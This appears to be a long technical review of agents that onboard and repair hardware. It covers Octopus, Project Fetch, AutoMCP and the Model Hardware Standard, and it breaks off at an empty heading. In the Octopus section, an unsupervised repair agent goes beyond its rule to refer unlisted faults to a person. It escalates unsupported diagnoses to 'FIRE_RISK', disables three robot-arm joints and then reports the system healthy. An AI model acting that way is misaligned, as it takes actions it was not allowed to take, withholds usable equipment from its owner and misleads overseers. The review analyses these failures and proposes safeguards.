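Fixing the names would solve only part of the problem. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that prompts the user again when an input schema becomes broader, though they couldn't determine the behavior of two. One real update added a parameter that lets an agent choose which command interpreter runs its commands. All the old calls still worked, so a simple compatibility check would have let the change through. A new version of a camera tool could similarly let the caller choose where on the computer to save the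 picture.

A tool's behavior can also change while its definition stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses even though the servers' version numbers hadn't changed. In Octopus, such a change can happen in at least two ways. The agent can pick another library during a new installation, or the daemon can rewrite a function.

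To detect these changes, ProbeID records a tool's responses to a set of test calls when someone first approves the tool. It later repeats a secret random sample of those calls and compares the results. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, an exact comparison needed 64 calls to reject every replacement that the test calls could expose.

The method would probably not work well for Octopus. Two pictures from the same camera are almost never identical, and 64 test calls to a robot arm would mean 64 movements. The mathematical guarantee behind ProbeID also assumes that the tests are independent, but an arm's response depends on where the last call left it. The first recording has to come from a working tool. A recording made right after the faulty OpenCV installation would have stored the error messages as the correct responses.

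A simpler option is to review one generated server, keep its code and library versions unchanged, and treat any later version as new software. The drawback is that the owner would have to either turn off the daemon's permission to rewrite code or review each repair before it takes effect.

### The robot arm and the camera rail

In the tests with device profiles, people contributed much more than a cable:

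| Device | What people supplied | What the agent produced |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam | The physical connection | Tools for taking pictures |
| SO-ARM101 robot arm | The assembled arm, its name, the disabled motor, the changed motor numbers and a rest rule for a joint that overheats | Tools for moving the arm, which the agent tested by moving it |
| Camera rail | The rail itself, the software on its microcontroller, its address, its commands and its safe limits | Three tools for moving the rail |

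The arm and a camera were connected to a Raspberry Pi. After deployment, the optional ARM step commanded the joints to move and checked that they did, which is better evidence than the motors' acknowledgement of a command. Simeon and colleagues explain that in the May version of this step, the agent read a calibration file from LeRobot to convert degrees into motor positions. Its instructions also covered switching on the motors at startup. A user with a different arm would need someone to supply an equivalent file and instructions.

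To test the rail, the developers connected it to the workstation along with the webcam and the arm. The agent produced seven tools in 286 seconds without a retry. The paper stresses that this took no longer than the webcam runs despite three times the hardware. But the agent may not have had much more code to write. Three of the seven tools were for the rail and four for everything else, whereas in run 1 the agent had written ten tools with neither the arm nor the rail attached.

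In the rail test, any movement after a computer connected came from a tool call. With no computer attached, the rail's own software moves it through a fixed sweep. Once a computer connects, the sweep stops and the rail waits for commands. The test showed that the rail moved on command, but not that it moved exactly the distance requested.

The developers had also written the rail's software themselves, which made it easy to describe. Someone with an old laboratory instrument and an incomplete manual would find this harder. The agent gave its identification of the rail a confidence of 1.0, the same as for the webcam, although it had recognized the rail from a person's description.

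### How the claims changed

The first version of the Octopus paper claimed that onboarding took 10 to 15 minutes and produced up to 30 tools. Other project material from the spring gave longer times. The Octopus website, *Universal agentic hardware control* (2026), gives about 20 minutes for an installation on the Raspberry Pi with the arm. Simeon and colleagues say in their presentation slides that installations of about 25 minutes are too slow for casual demonstrations.

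The revised figures are a median of about four and a half minutes and between 5 and 13 tools. The new runs took place on a workstation, and Simeon and colleagues had already noted that the Pi takes longer. The specifications had also become much shorter, the optional steps were off, and the agent wrote fewer tools. Because of these differences, the shorter time should not be read as a fivefold improvement in speed. Gemini 3 Flash was already the default model in May, so a change of model probably doesn't explain the difference. Nobody can say how much each of the other factors contributed without running both versions on the same computer.

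The first version of the paper described repair tests in which the developers caused failures on purpose. The revised version replaces these with 33 repair episodes that arose during normal operation. The developers argue that deliberate failures would test the daemon only against problems they had thought of, and the OpenCV fault is one they might have missed.

But a list of repairs leaves out any fault the daemon failed to notice, so the revised paper gives no detection rate or average recovery time. If the developers had caused the faults deliberately, they would have known how many there were and could have calculated the share the daemon detected. The 33 episodes are also a lopsided sample, since 19 come from a single stretch on the robot arm in which the agent responded to a hot motor with increasingly strict restrictions.

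## Octopus: eleven hours of unattended repair on a robot arm

After onboarding the SO-ARM101 robot arm on the Raspberry Pi, Simeon and colleagues left the repair daemon running unsupervised for 11 hours and 17 minutes. Every five minutes, an agent checked the server (the WATCH stage), and if it reported a problem, an agent tried to repair it (the HEAL stage). Of the run's 24 repair episodes, the first five dealt with a real fault. In the other 19, the agent responded to one hot motor by repeatedly tightening limits until it had shut down three of the arm's joints.

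### The first seven hours

The agent found nothing to repair for the first 4 hours and 5 minutes. It then noticed that expected log entries were missing, because the generated server was writing its log to one location while the instructions for WATCH told the agent to look in another. The agent concluded that the server was crashing repeatedly without leaving an error message, and it solved the problem on the fifth attempt. The five attempts took about 52 minutes, judging by the other times in the paper. The server then stayed healthy for 2 hours and 17 minutes.

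Simeon and colleagues consider this diagnosis correct, and harder than responding to an error message because the agent had to reason from a missing log. But a log can be missing because the server has crashed or because it is running normally and logging elsewhere. The agent needed other evidence to tell the two apart, such as whether the process was still running.

### From one hot joint to a fire risk

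The next problem began with a genuine heat signal from the elbow motor. The agent limited the motor's torque and changed the settings that determine how hard it corrects position errors. It also wrote a duty cycle, a rule that makes the motor rest part of the time. Simeon and colleagues judge the agent's first action correct.

They also think a software library couldn't have provided this. The motor's library gives access to all these settings, but a sensible heat policy depends on the particular arm and how people use it. The agent went further here than Simeon and colleagues had expected in May, though the device profile's rest rule gave it an example to follow.

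Over the next 2 hours and 36 minutes, the agent made a new repair about every eight minutes and never relaxed a limit. Its diagnosis also became more severe, going from one hot joint to sheared gears, then to tiny fractures in the arm's structure, and finally to a status called `FIRE_RISK`. Under that status, the agent set three joints to zero, which presumably means zero torque, and applied a lock with no planned release.

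The motors report only position, load, voltage and temperature. These readings can show that a motor is hot, but they can't reveal a tiny fracture. Position and load might hint at a damaged gear if a joint keeps missing its target, but a low torque limit can have the same effect, and the agent had just imposed one. According to the paper, the available readings supported almost none of the escalation, and images from the camera, which was pointed at the arm throughout, never confirmed any of it.

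For the last 1 hour and 27 minutes, the daemon reported that the system was healthy because it detected no faults. The agent had disabled every joint that could report one. The daemon did not check whether the arm could still move. A test that commanded a small movement would have exposed the problem immediately.

HEAL's rules should have prevented most of this. A spreading mechanical failure isn't on its list, so the agent should have left it to a person. The rule against deleting tools didn't help either, since an agent can keep the tool for moving the elbow and still leave the elbow unable to move.

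### How a conclusion becomes evidence

The daemon keeps its conclusions in the running text summary, which the agent reads and rewrites at each check. The readings behind a conclusion may be gone by the next check, but the agent still reads the conclusion alongside the new readings. Octopus has no operation that marks a conclusion as outdated or removes it.

The following example is constructed, with invented temperatures and wording, to show how a claim can grow over three checks:

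| Check | New readings | Summary the agent reads | Summary the agent writes | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elbow at 65 °C | Nothing about the elbow | "Elbow hot, possibly from friction." | Lower the torque limit |
| 2 | Elbow at 58 °C, stops 3° short of its target | "Elbow hot, possibly from friction." | "Friction continues despite the torque limit. Gears may be worn." | Lower the limit again |
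| 3 | Elbow at 50 °C, stops 8° short of its target | "Friction continues despite the torque limit. Gears may be worn." | "Gear damage in the elbow is getting worse." | Disable the elbow |

The temperature falls at every check, so the original problem is going away. The elbow misses its target because the motor has become too weak to lift the arm, but the agent has just read about friction and takes the miss as a sign of damage. By the third check, "may be worn" has become a claim that the damage is getting worse, although none of the readings measure the condition of the gears. Once the elbow is off, no later reading can show that the claim is wrong.

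*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of trap in ordinary software. In its example, an agent gets several timeouts from a web service, records that the service has failed and stops using it. The cause may have been a temporary limit on requests, but the agent never finds out because it doesn't try again. The paper's remedy is to store several possible explanations, each with a probability. For the elbow, the agent could have kept both "worn gears" and "torque limit too low", the second of which suggests an easy test.

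Simeon and colleagues call the steady tightening the "equilibrium" of this arrangement, meaning that such a system should be expected to end up there. One run can't establish that, and they didn't repeat it without the summary or give the recorded readings to an agent with no memory of the earlier checks. The missing operation explains why a claim can survive, but for the claim to grow, the agent also has to treat each disappointing result as a sign that the last repair was too mild.

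### Other agents that trusted their own notes

Several studies from 2026 make the explanation more plausible. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote a text memory after every step of a simulated science task. The agent kept, through several updates, a claim that a metal pot contained an unknown substance, although the simulation repeatedly reported that the pot was empty. In one update, the agent corrected a false claim about its own location but left the one about the pot unchanged.

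The false claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, so errors in a rewritten summary aren't always permanent. Choi and colleagues also chose this episode after the fact, and it came from a small model with three billion parameters. The episode shows that a written claim can persist despite contrary observations, but not how often this happens.

Min and Chen (2026) provide better numbers in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. They studied software agents that had a model periodically replace their earlier history with a summary, and traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any output from the environment, and three contradicted an output.

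But their summaries differed from the one on the robot arm in that only about a fifth of the unsupported entries about decisions and open tasks reappeared in the next summary. The model mostly wrote new ones each time. Removing the unsupported entries once would therefore not have been enough, and the same is probably true of Octopus, because an agent can reach a bad conclusion again after it has been removed.

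Neither study removed a false belief to see whether the agent would recover. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes such a test with agents that learned by writing text files. One agent had recorded that its block-placing action was unreliable and that it should throw blocks instead. After the researchers erased this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports a more mixed result. It reran 16 simulated household tasks in which an agent had kept writing nearly identical notes about its failures. Without the notes, the agent solved two of the tasks on the first attempt; it had needed seven and eight attempts with them. It still failed the other 14. These runs used GPT-3.5, an old model, but they show that written memory can be harmful in some tasks and have little to do with the failure in others.

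### Four proposed fixes

Simeon and colleagues propose four changes that they say would take little work, because each would need only new text in the specifications. They implemented none of them.

The paper's first proposal is to let direct observations override the summary. Both currently go into the prompt with equal weight. In the constructed example, the agent would have to accept that a motor at 50 °C is no longer overheating, even if the summary contradicts the reading. The rule would probably work well for temperature but less well for the gears, because the camera can't see inside the motor. The paper says in one place that the camera didn't confirm the agent's claims and in another that the source of direct evidence "disagreed throughout". If that source is the camera, a picture of a normal-looking arm is weak evidence against a tiny fracture.

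Ordinary code could also collect the observations, so that the agent doesn't have to decide which ones matter. Dixit and colleagues tried this by extracting failed actions from the log and putting them directly into the prompt. None of the 121 original notes on the 16 tasks named the correct object, but with the extracted failures, 134 of 156 notes did. The agent still solved only three of the tasks, so better notes did not make up for its limited ability.

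The second proposal would require every claim to cite the reading behind it. This would rule out "sheared gears", since no reading shows them. Min and Chen tested a related rule, in which a separate model removes summary entries that have no source. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But their rule also accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false claim that gets through once can be cited as its own source in the next summary. The rule for Octopus should accept only readings, to prevent this.

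For a citation to help, the agent must also still be able to look up the reading. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores an agent's conclusions separately from the original observations and links the two. When a test fails or the agent withdraws a conclusion, the system brings the linked observations back into the prompt. On 150 programming tasks, recovering the evidence behind finished work raised the success rate from 80.0% to 86.9%. An equivalent for the arm would be a file of timestamped motor readings, which would take very little space.

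The third proposal is to let claims expire unless new evidence supports them. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared agents that stored lessons from earlier tasks with agents that discarded those lessons after use and kept only the record of what happened. The agents that discarded their lessons did better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

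But a claim's effects can remain after it expires. If the agent's suspicion of worn gears expires, the low torque limit stays in the server's code and the elbow still misses its target, so the agent could reach the same conclusion again. Wang and colleagues warn about this route, in which an error affects the record and an agent then relearns the error from that record. Expiry can also remove a true claim. Once the agent has disabled a hot joint, the joint cools and produces no new evidence that it overheats under load. The claim could then expire, and the agent might switch the joint back on and overheat it again.

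Expiry therefore needs more than a timer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that a system can mark a claim as superseded only if it stores the old and current versions, with the date and authority of each. Many plain-text memories can't do that, and Octopus's summary is plain text.

The last proposal would require a person to confirm anything irreversible. This would have stopped the final lock, or at least delayed it. It would not have stopped the earlier repairs, because they were small and reversible, such as slightly lowering a torque limit, but together they had already made the arm much less useful. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) adds an approval step before every repair, where a policy decides whether a person must confirm it, and a check afterwards that the system has recovered. For Octopus, such a policy could require confirmation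 after, say, the third consecutive repair to the same joint.

All four changes would still depend on the agent following written instructions. HEAL already included an instruction to report unlisted faults to a person, but the agent made 19 repairs anyway. A limit on consecutive repairs would be more dependable if a few lines of ordinary code in the daemon enforced it.

### The record of 33 repairs

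Simeon and colleagues list every repair episode from all the deployments in their revised paper:

| Kind of fault | Episodes | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken library | 1 | Repaired in 58 seconds; a camera picture confirmed the repair |
| Dead server, crashing without an error message | 5 | Solved at the fifth episode; healthy for 2 hours 17 minutes afterwards |
| Device at a new address | 3 | New discovery without human help; 355 seconds in run 4 |
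| Broken tool | 5 | The new functions were more robust than the originals |
| Not on HEAL's list | 19 | The first action was correct; the limits only became tighter after that |
| **Total** | **33** | |

Each episode is one repair attempt, so several episodes can involve the same fault. The five attempts on the crashing server concerned one problem, and all 19 in the last row followed from one hot motor. The table therefore covers at most 11 separate faults (1 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 1). The labels are also imprecise, since no device had moved in at least two of the three episodes under "device at a new address".

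The heat problem supports the developers' decision to record natural failures, since a test of unplugged cables and missing libraries would have made the daemon look much better than it did here. The record also preserves the order of events, so it shows how each repair built on the last, which a success rate for individual repairs would have hidden.

The Octopus record can't show what would have happened without the repairs. The elbow might have cooled after the first torque limit, or after a few minutes of rest with no repair. An experiment with deliberate faults can make that comparison. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports one in which a self-repairing system completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for a system that only retried. The study also counted silent failures, where a system returns a plausible but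 wrong result. The disabled arm's "healthy" report was a failure of this kind, and the Octopus record doesn't show how many others there were.

### Why the direction of the error mattered

The developers write that the escalation was "benign here only by direction". Each mistaken conclusion led the agent to reduce torque, add rest or switch a joint off, so the arm ended up motionless. The owner lost the use of it and received a false report, but the arm didn't hit anything.

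The same memory could instead have led the agent to use more force. Suppose the agent had first noticed that the elbow was missing its target and had written "motor too weak". It could have raised the torque limit. If something was blocking the elbow, the elbow would still have fallen short, and the agent could have raised the limit again. Each step would have seemed to follow from the last, as the steps toward a shutdown did, but the arm would have pushed harder and harder against the obstacle.

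Reducing motion isn't always safer, either. An arm that loses torque can fall or drop what it is holding, and a cooling pump causes harm when it stops. The agent's caution happened to suit a small teaching arm with nothing important in its gripper.

*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) addresses a similar danger in ordinary software, where an automatic repair changes a running program's state and the program then uses that state in a high-risk operation. It adds a guard that detects and blocks unsafe repairs. Octopus has no such guard, and HEAL may rewrite even the coded temperature and voltage limits, because they are part of the generated server. A maximum torque would be safe from a mistaken repair only if it were stored where the agent couldn't change it.

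## Project Fetch: how long it takes to connect to an unfamiliar robot

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran two experiments that, unlike the Octopus tests, timed people as well as an agent. In August 2025, it timed two teams of its employees as they connected computers to a commercial robot dog and programmed it. It later gave much of the same work to a newer Claude model without a team and published those times in June 2026.

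### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first experiment. Anthropic randomly split eight researchers and engineers, none with extensive robotics experience, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, while the other had only the internet and its own knowledge.

The teams had one day to make the robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of artificial grass. They first steered it with the manufacturer's controller to get used to the hardware. Next, they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball. Finally, they had to write a program that would make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself, which also required localization, a way of plotting the robot's position relative to where it had been.

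The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks in the experiment, and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect to this robot, and some of the online information about them is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, ruled out the easiest method too early and still had no connection at lunch. The organizers eventually gave the team a hint, and it would probably have taken longer to connect without one. Connecting to the lidar was even harder. One member kept working on it while the others moved on, and got usable data only near the end of the day.

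The team with Claude explored the possible methods faster and avoided some of the false claims. According to *Can AI Program a Robot Dog?*, a secondhand article apparently based on Anthropic's video of the experiment, Claude also wrote a "dog server" that let several laptops share the robot's camera feed. If that is accurate, the team had built something close to a tool server, though it served people's laptops and had no typed tools.

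After the connection worked, Claude's advantage was less clear. The team without Claude finished both its steering program and localization sooner. But its steering program was harder to use because it showed the operator occasional still images, while the other team had live video. In localization, the team with Claude had a nearly correct solution in about the same time, with only the coordinates flipped, but it tried a different approach, which failed, before returning to fix the first one.

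Before the experiment, Anthropic had also tried Opus 4.1 without any human help. *Project Fetch*, the report on the second phase (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), recounts that the model couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. In August 2025, four programmers working without the model were held up for half a day by the same step, while programmers working with it connected fairly quickly.

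### The same work without a team

For the rerun, Ilie and colleagues ran three trials of Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning effort in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task.

The rerun left out the work with the physical controller. It also didn't time a person fetching the ball with Claude's steering program, though the researchers confirmed the program worked. This left five tasks with times to compare: connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing the steering program, localization and detecting the ball. Both human teams had finished the first four, but only the team with Claude had finished ball detection.

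| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar, steering program and localization | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four tasks and ball detection | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Total lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Across four tasks, Opus 4.7 took about 9.5 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 was 18.9 times faster than that team and 37.7 times faster than the team without Claude. Subtracting the first row from the second gives the times for ball detection, which were 83 minutes for the team with Claude and about two and a half minutes for Opus 4.7.

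Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to connect to the camera and the lidar and complete two other tasks, so the two connections together took less than that. Ilie and colleagues report that the model was at least ten times faster on every task that a human team finished. Its times varied little between trials, except that one ball-detection trial took much longer, probably because the model chose an outdated algorithm.

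Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, and the team without Claude wrote almost as little as Opus 4.7. The four people on the team with Claude each worked with their own copy of it and tried several approaches in parallel. They also had side projects, including a controller that accepted commands in ordinary language. Much of their extra code was probably exploration that a single agent with a list of tasks had no reason to do.

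The times also count a team of four as one worker. If all four people had worked on the four shared tasks throughout, 181 minutes would have meant about 12 hours of labor, so the labor saved could be greater than the ratio suggests. On the other hand, the researcher who plugged in the laptop may have made the connection easier by choosing how the two machines would communicate. The team without Claude had lost hours over that choice.

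The 2026 experiment also had no new human team. The ratio of 18.9 therefore reflects both a better model and the removal of the people, and does not separate their effects. Neither experiment measured how long a programmer takes with Opus 4.7, which would help someone decide whether to supervise an agent closely or leave it alone.

### Connecting to a robot and controlling it

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The team with Claude had failed at the same point in August. People could fetch the ball by controlling the robot by hand after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely write one too, with more time and supporting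 software.

Connecting is mostly a search for a method that works. An agent tries a library or a network address and either receives data or doesn't. A failed attempt usually wastes only time, and the agent can save a working method for later. In contrast, a program that nudges a ball must detect that the ball is going off course, relate the error to the last push and correct the next one while the ball is still rolling. A slightly wrong push changes the problem because it moves the ball to a new position.

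A near-collision in August also happened after the connection was working. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. A typed tool with sensible limits on speed and duration would have accepted this command, because neither number was unusual and the danger came from the position of the table.

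Both phases of Project Fetch also left out the hardest part of control. Ilie and colleagues note that no task required low-level work such as developing a policy for the robot's motors. Claude had to decide where the robot should go, but not how each leg should move.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder part with the same kind of robot, the Unitree Go2, mostly in simulation. The researchers gave models several ways to control it, from setting the forces in its joints to sending walking commands to a pretrained controller. Models that had to control the joints directly mostly failed, even though the simulation was paused while they chose each command. Without the pause, the robot would have needed about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

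The models did better when they wrote a program to control the joints, because the program could react without waiting for the model. With this approach, Opus 4.7 and several other models kept the simulated robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to demonstrate stable balance. This is consistent with Octopus excluding devices that have strict timing requirements.

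The models could complete simple navigation tasks when a pretrained controller handled the legs. But none steered a real Go2 once around an office hallway circuit using only its camera. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others wrongly registered a turn as complete. In another run, Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can, classed it as out of the way and walked the robot into it. The robot's leg caught on the can and dragged it for a couple of meters. The connection was working in all these runs.

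One of the most useful additions was a simple compass reading, which gave the direction the robot was facing in degrees. When Berman and colleagues gave it to the models, scores on the simulated navigation tasks rose for every configuration they tested. A colored overlay showing distances made little difference and slightly hurt the stronger models. The choice of tools in a generated server can therefore matter as much as whether each tool works. A server that offers only a camera and a walking command might pass every connection test but leave out the heading, which the calling agent needs to use the robot well.

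Models had similar difficulties with a drone. Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, run with the company Andon Labs, divided the job of finding and following a person in an office into five tasks. Andon Labs set a baseline for each using algorithms its staff had developed with coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached the baseline on four tasks in at least one of ten simulations, but its average did so on only three. It couldn't map the rooms accurately enough, and in a test with the real drone it flew toward a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Connecting to the drone wasn't one of the five tasks, so the project provides evidence about controlling a drone but little about connecting to one.

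### What the times imply for other devices

Project Fetch is good evidence that a recent coding agent can connect to one well-documented robot within minutes. There were few trials, but the difference between nine and a half minutes and three hours is too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain. The bigger weakness is probably that it is unclear how far the result applies to other people and other devices.

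Everyone in the comparison worked at Anthropic and used Claude every day, and those on the team without it said that losing it felt strange. Anthropic expects a smaller difference between teams less familiar with AI, because people with Claude would need time to learn to use it and people without it would be less disoriented. An experienced robotics engineer might also have known the right connection method from the start. Anthropic designed the tasks, ran both phases, judged success and sells the model, so an independent replication would be valuable.

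The improvement since August 2025 may not come entirely from the model, either. Better guides to the robot could have appeared online in the meantime, or Opus 4.7's training data could have included more material about it. Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general improvements in the models rather than a concerted effort on robotics. They don't report running Opus 4.1 again in 2026 with the same laptop, harness and prompt, which would have helped to separate these explanations. If the old model had still got stuck, better online documentation would have been an unlikely cause.

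The robot was unfamiliar to the participants, but it was a commercial product with a known name and plenty of public information. In Octopus's terms, it is a device that an agent can look up once somebody has named it. The people without Claude were slow largely because they had too many methods to choose from and believed some bad advice. An agent that reads quickly and tests one method after another is well suited to that problem, so similar time savings seem plausible for other popular devices with several libraries and conflicting instructions.

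The savings would probably be smaller for both standard and homemade devices. A webcam already works through a standard driver, so there are few hours to save. For a homemade device such as Octopus's camera rail, a faster search can't find commands that nobody has published. The ratio of 18.9 therefore shouldn't be used to estimate savings on devices in general, or to support the claim that agents reduce weeks of work to hours on other equipment.

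The nine and a half minutes also cover only part of onboarding. The agent had to get data from the robot, steer it and plot its position, but it didn't have to turn these functions into typed tools, deploy a lasting server for other agents or repair that server after an update. Octopus's webcam runs included building the tools and deploying the server, but for a much simpler device, so neither experiment timed the whole job for a walking robot.

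The comparison also leaves out the work of the researcher, who was there to accept or refuse the agent's commands and decide when it could go on to the next task. The times therefore describe supervised work, whereas Octopus moves from one stage to the next without asking the user. Removing the supervisor would save a few more minutes of a person's time, but then nobody would be there to refuse a command before the robot moved.

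## AutoMCP and the Model Hardware Standard: starting from a written description

In the Octopus tests and in Project Fetch, the agent had to work out how to communicate with the hardware. Two other approaches avoid much of that search because a person or manufacturer describes the interface first. AutoMCP is a research program that turns an existing description of a web service into an MCP server. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which Anthropic developed with the biomedical research center HHMI Janelia, is a shared way to describe physical devices to agents.

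### Compiling a server from an OpenAPI file

Many companies let programs use their services through a REST API, a set of web addresses that accept ordinary HTTP requests. OpenAPI is a common format for describing such an interface. An OpenAPI file lists each operation with its address, parameters and their types, and specifies how a program must log in.

Most MCP servers are a thin layer over an interface of this kind. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examined 114 official MCP servers and found that 88.6% relied at least partly on the vendor's REST API. Of the 87 servers that relied on it entirely, 92% did little more than pass requests along. Yet under 5% of the tools in those simple servers used code generated from an OpenAPI file.

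Suppose the maker of a network camera had published this entry:

```yaml
/pictures:
  post:
    operationId: capture_image
    summary: Take one still picture
    parameters:
      - name: width
        in: query
        required: true
        schema: { type: integer }
```

AutoMCP would turn the entry into a tool that takes a picture and accepts a whole number for the width. It first reads the file and finds the base address, the part of the web address that all operations share. Next, it replaces cross-references with the full definitions and fixes common faults, such as duplicate operation identifiers. It then creates a settings file with blanks for the keys or passwords the service requires. For each operation, it writes a schema and a Python function that adds the credentials, sends the request and returns the reply. The output is a server that a client can start.

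This basic version of AutoMCP is an ordinary translation program without a language model, so the same OpenAPI file should produce the same tools every time. Unlike in Octopus, a rule that an owner writes about a tool should therefore still apply after a new installation, as long as the vendor hasn't changed the file.

The only manual step that Mastouri and colleagues name is entering the credentials. But the vendors had already described their interfaces, and the study doesn't measure how long that took.

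### How often the generated tools worked

The current version of the study gives results for 77 interfaces (its abstract mentions 80) with 8,890 operations. Mastouri and colleagues tested a sample of 2,190 operations with Claude as the client. They told Claude which tool to call and supplied valid values, so the test measured whether the servers worked, not whether a model could choose the right tool.

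The researchers counted a call as successful only if the service accepted it and they could confirm the intended effect, for example by looking up a record the call was meant to create. Octopus counted a run as successful once the server listed its tools, which is a much easier test to pass.

The reported result was 1,666 successful calls, or 76%. For 59 of the 77 interfaces, every sampled call worked. The failures were concentrated in the other 18, and in 15 of these, all or most calls failed because one mistake in the OpenAPI file affected nearly every request. GitHub and Stripe alone accounted for 232 of the 524 failures. The mistakes fell into five groups, and some interfaces had more than one:

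| Defect in the OpenAPI file | Interfaces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong login method | 8 | Apaleo's file left out the address that issues access tokens |
| Unusable base address | 7 | ADP's file contained a placeholder instead of an address |
| Undocumented header or token prefix | 5 | Notion requires a version header that its file didn't mention |
| Operation wrongly marked as public | 2 | Notion's file marked an operation as public, but the service required a login |
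| Wrong parameter type | 1 | GitLab's file gave project identifiers as whole numbers, but the service expected text |

The 76% success rate may be too high. The row for Twelve Data, a financial data service, shows 5 successes in 161 calls and no defect. The study's totals add up only if Twelve Data had 156 successes in 156 calls. If the row is right, the overall success rate was 69% (1,515 of 2,195).

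### Repairing the file and choosing the tools

Mastouri and colleagues then added a repair program, SpecFix, which compares the OpenAPI file with the vendor's online documentation. Fixed rules flag contradictions, such as a login requirement that appears in the documentation but not in the file. GPT-4.1 then checks whether the problem is real and proposes the smallest correction. SpecFix handles only the first three kinds of defect in the table, which caused most of the failures.

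With these repairs, the reported success rate rose to 94.2%, or 2,063 calls. The true gain was probably a little smaller, because the results for the individual interfaces add up to 2,054. The repairs also broke ten calls that had worked before, mostly because SpecFix inferred from too little evidence that a service required a login.

Three of the 19 corrections were wrong. In two of them, GPT-4.1 couldn't find a usable base address in the documentation and filled in `https://api.example.com`. Judging by the results, the two services were Milvus and VictoriaMetrics, databases that people can run on their own computers. Each installation has its own address, so the vendor can't publish the right one. Similarly, the manufacturer of a robot arm can describe its commands, but not which port a particular arm is connected to or which of its motors the owner has disabled.

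A complete description can also produce too many tools. The median interface in the test had 73 operations, and earlier studies found that models choose tools less accurately as the list grows. Programmers who write servers by hand are more selective. Among 42 official servers with an OpenAPI file to compare, the median offered 19% of the available operations. Programmers usually left out operations that managed permissions, user accounts or settings, and were also less likely to include deletions.

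AutoMCP can imitate this by removing the kinds of operation that programmers usually omit and merging some closely related ones, which reduced the median to 49 tools. But it removes an operation only if every label on it belongs to an omitted category. A deletion that is also labelled as data storage would therefore stay, and the server would carry it out with the owner's credentials. Somebody still has to decide which of the operations listed in an OpenAPI file an agent should be allowed to use.

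None of the 77 interfaces belonged to a physical device. The method should work for a device with a web interface and an accurate OpenAPI file, but it can't help with a robot arm on a serial port, which has no such file.

### How the Model Hardware Standard describes a device

Anthropic released MHS as a research preview on August 27, 2026. Laboratories and manufacturers have to apply for access. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that MHS works with any language model, but equipment without a programming interface can't connect. Anthropic is asking the manufacturers of such equipment to build in support.

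The central part of MHS is a standardized driver for each device. The driver accepts two basic kinds of command: `read`, which gets a value such as a temperature, and `write`, which sets one. It also announces the device on the network in a standard format so agents and other devices can find it.

These commands are not enough to use a device safely. In an invented example, an agent can read a laboratory heater's temperature and set it to anything up to 120 °C. But the laboratory's plastic trays soften at 80 °C, and only the people who work there know this.

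The driver therefore has tags in which people write such facts in ordinary language. Anthropic's example is the weight of a robot arm, which an agent needs to know but may not be able to learn from code. People can fill in the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their setup. The driver uses the tags to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent that has never used the heater could read this file before sending its first command.

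The agent can then control the device by calling tools over MCP, entering commands in a shell, or writing a code file that combines commands for one or more devices. Code files are for work that takes a long time or has to happen faster than a model can respond. In one test, Claude moved a laser beam slightly, checked the effect through a camera and repeated this until it understood the adjustment. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command, without using the model at each step.

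MCP is only one of these routes, and MHS standardizes what lies behind the server, which MCP leaves to whoever writes the code. MHS is therefore neither a replacement for MCP nor simply a collection of MCP servers. Amazon's robotics library is an example of how MHS could work with other software. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* explains that a developer will be able to switch an agent to an MHS network by changing one setting, and that simulated robots can appear on the network too. A laboratory could then test an agent's program in simulation before running it on a real arm.

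### What the partners reported

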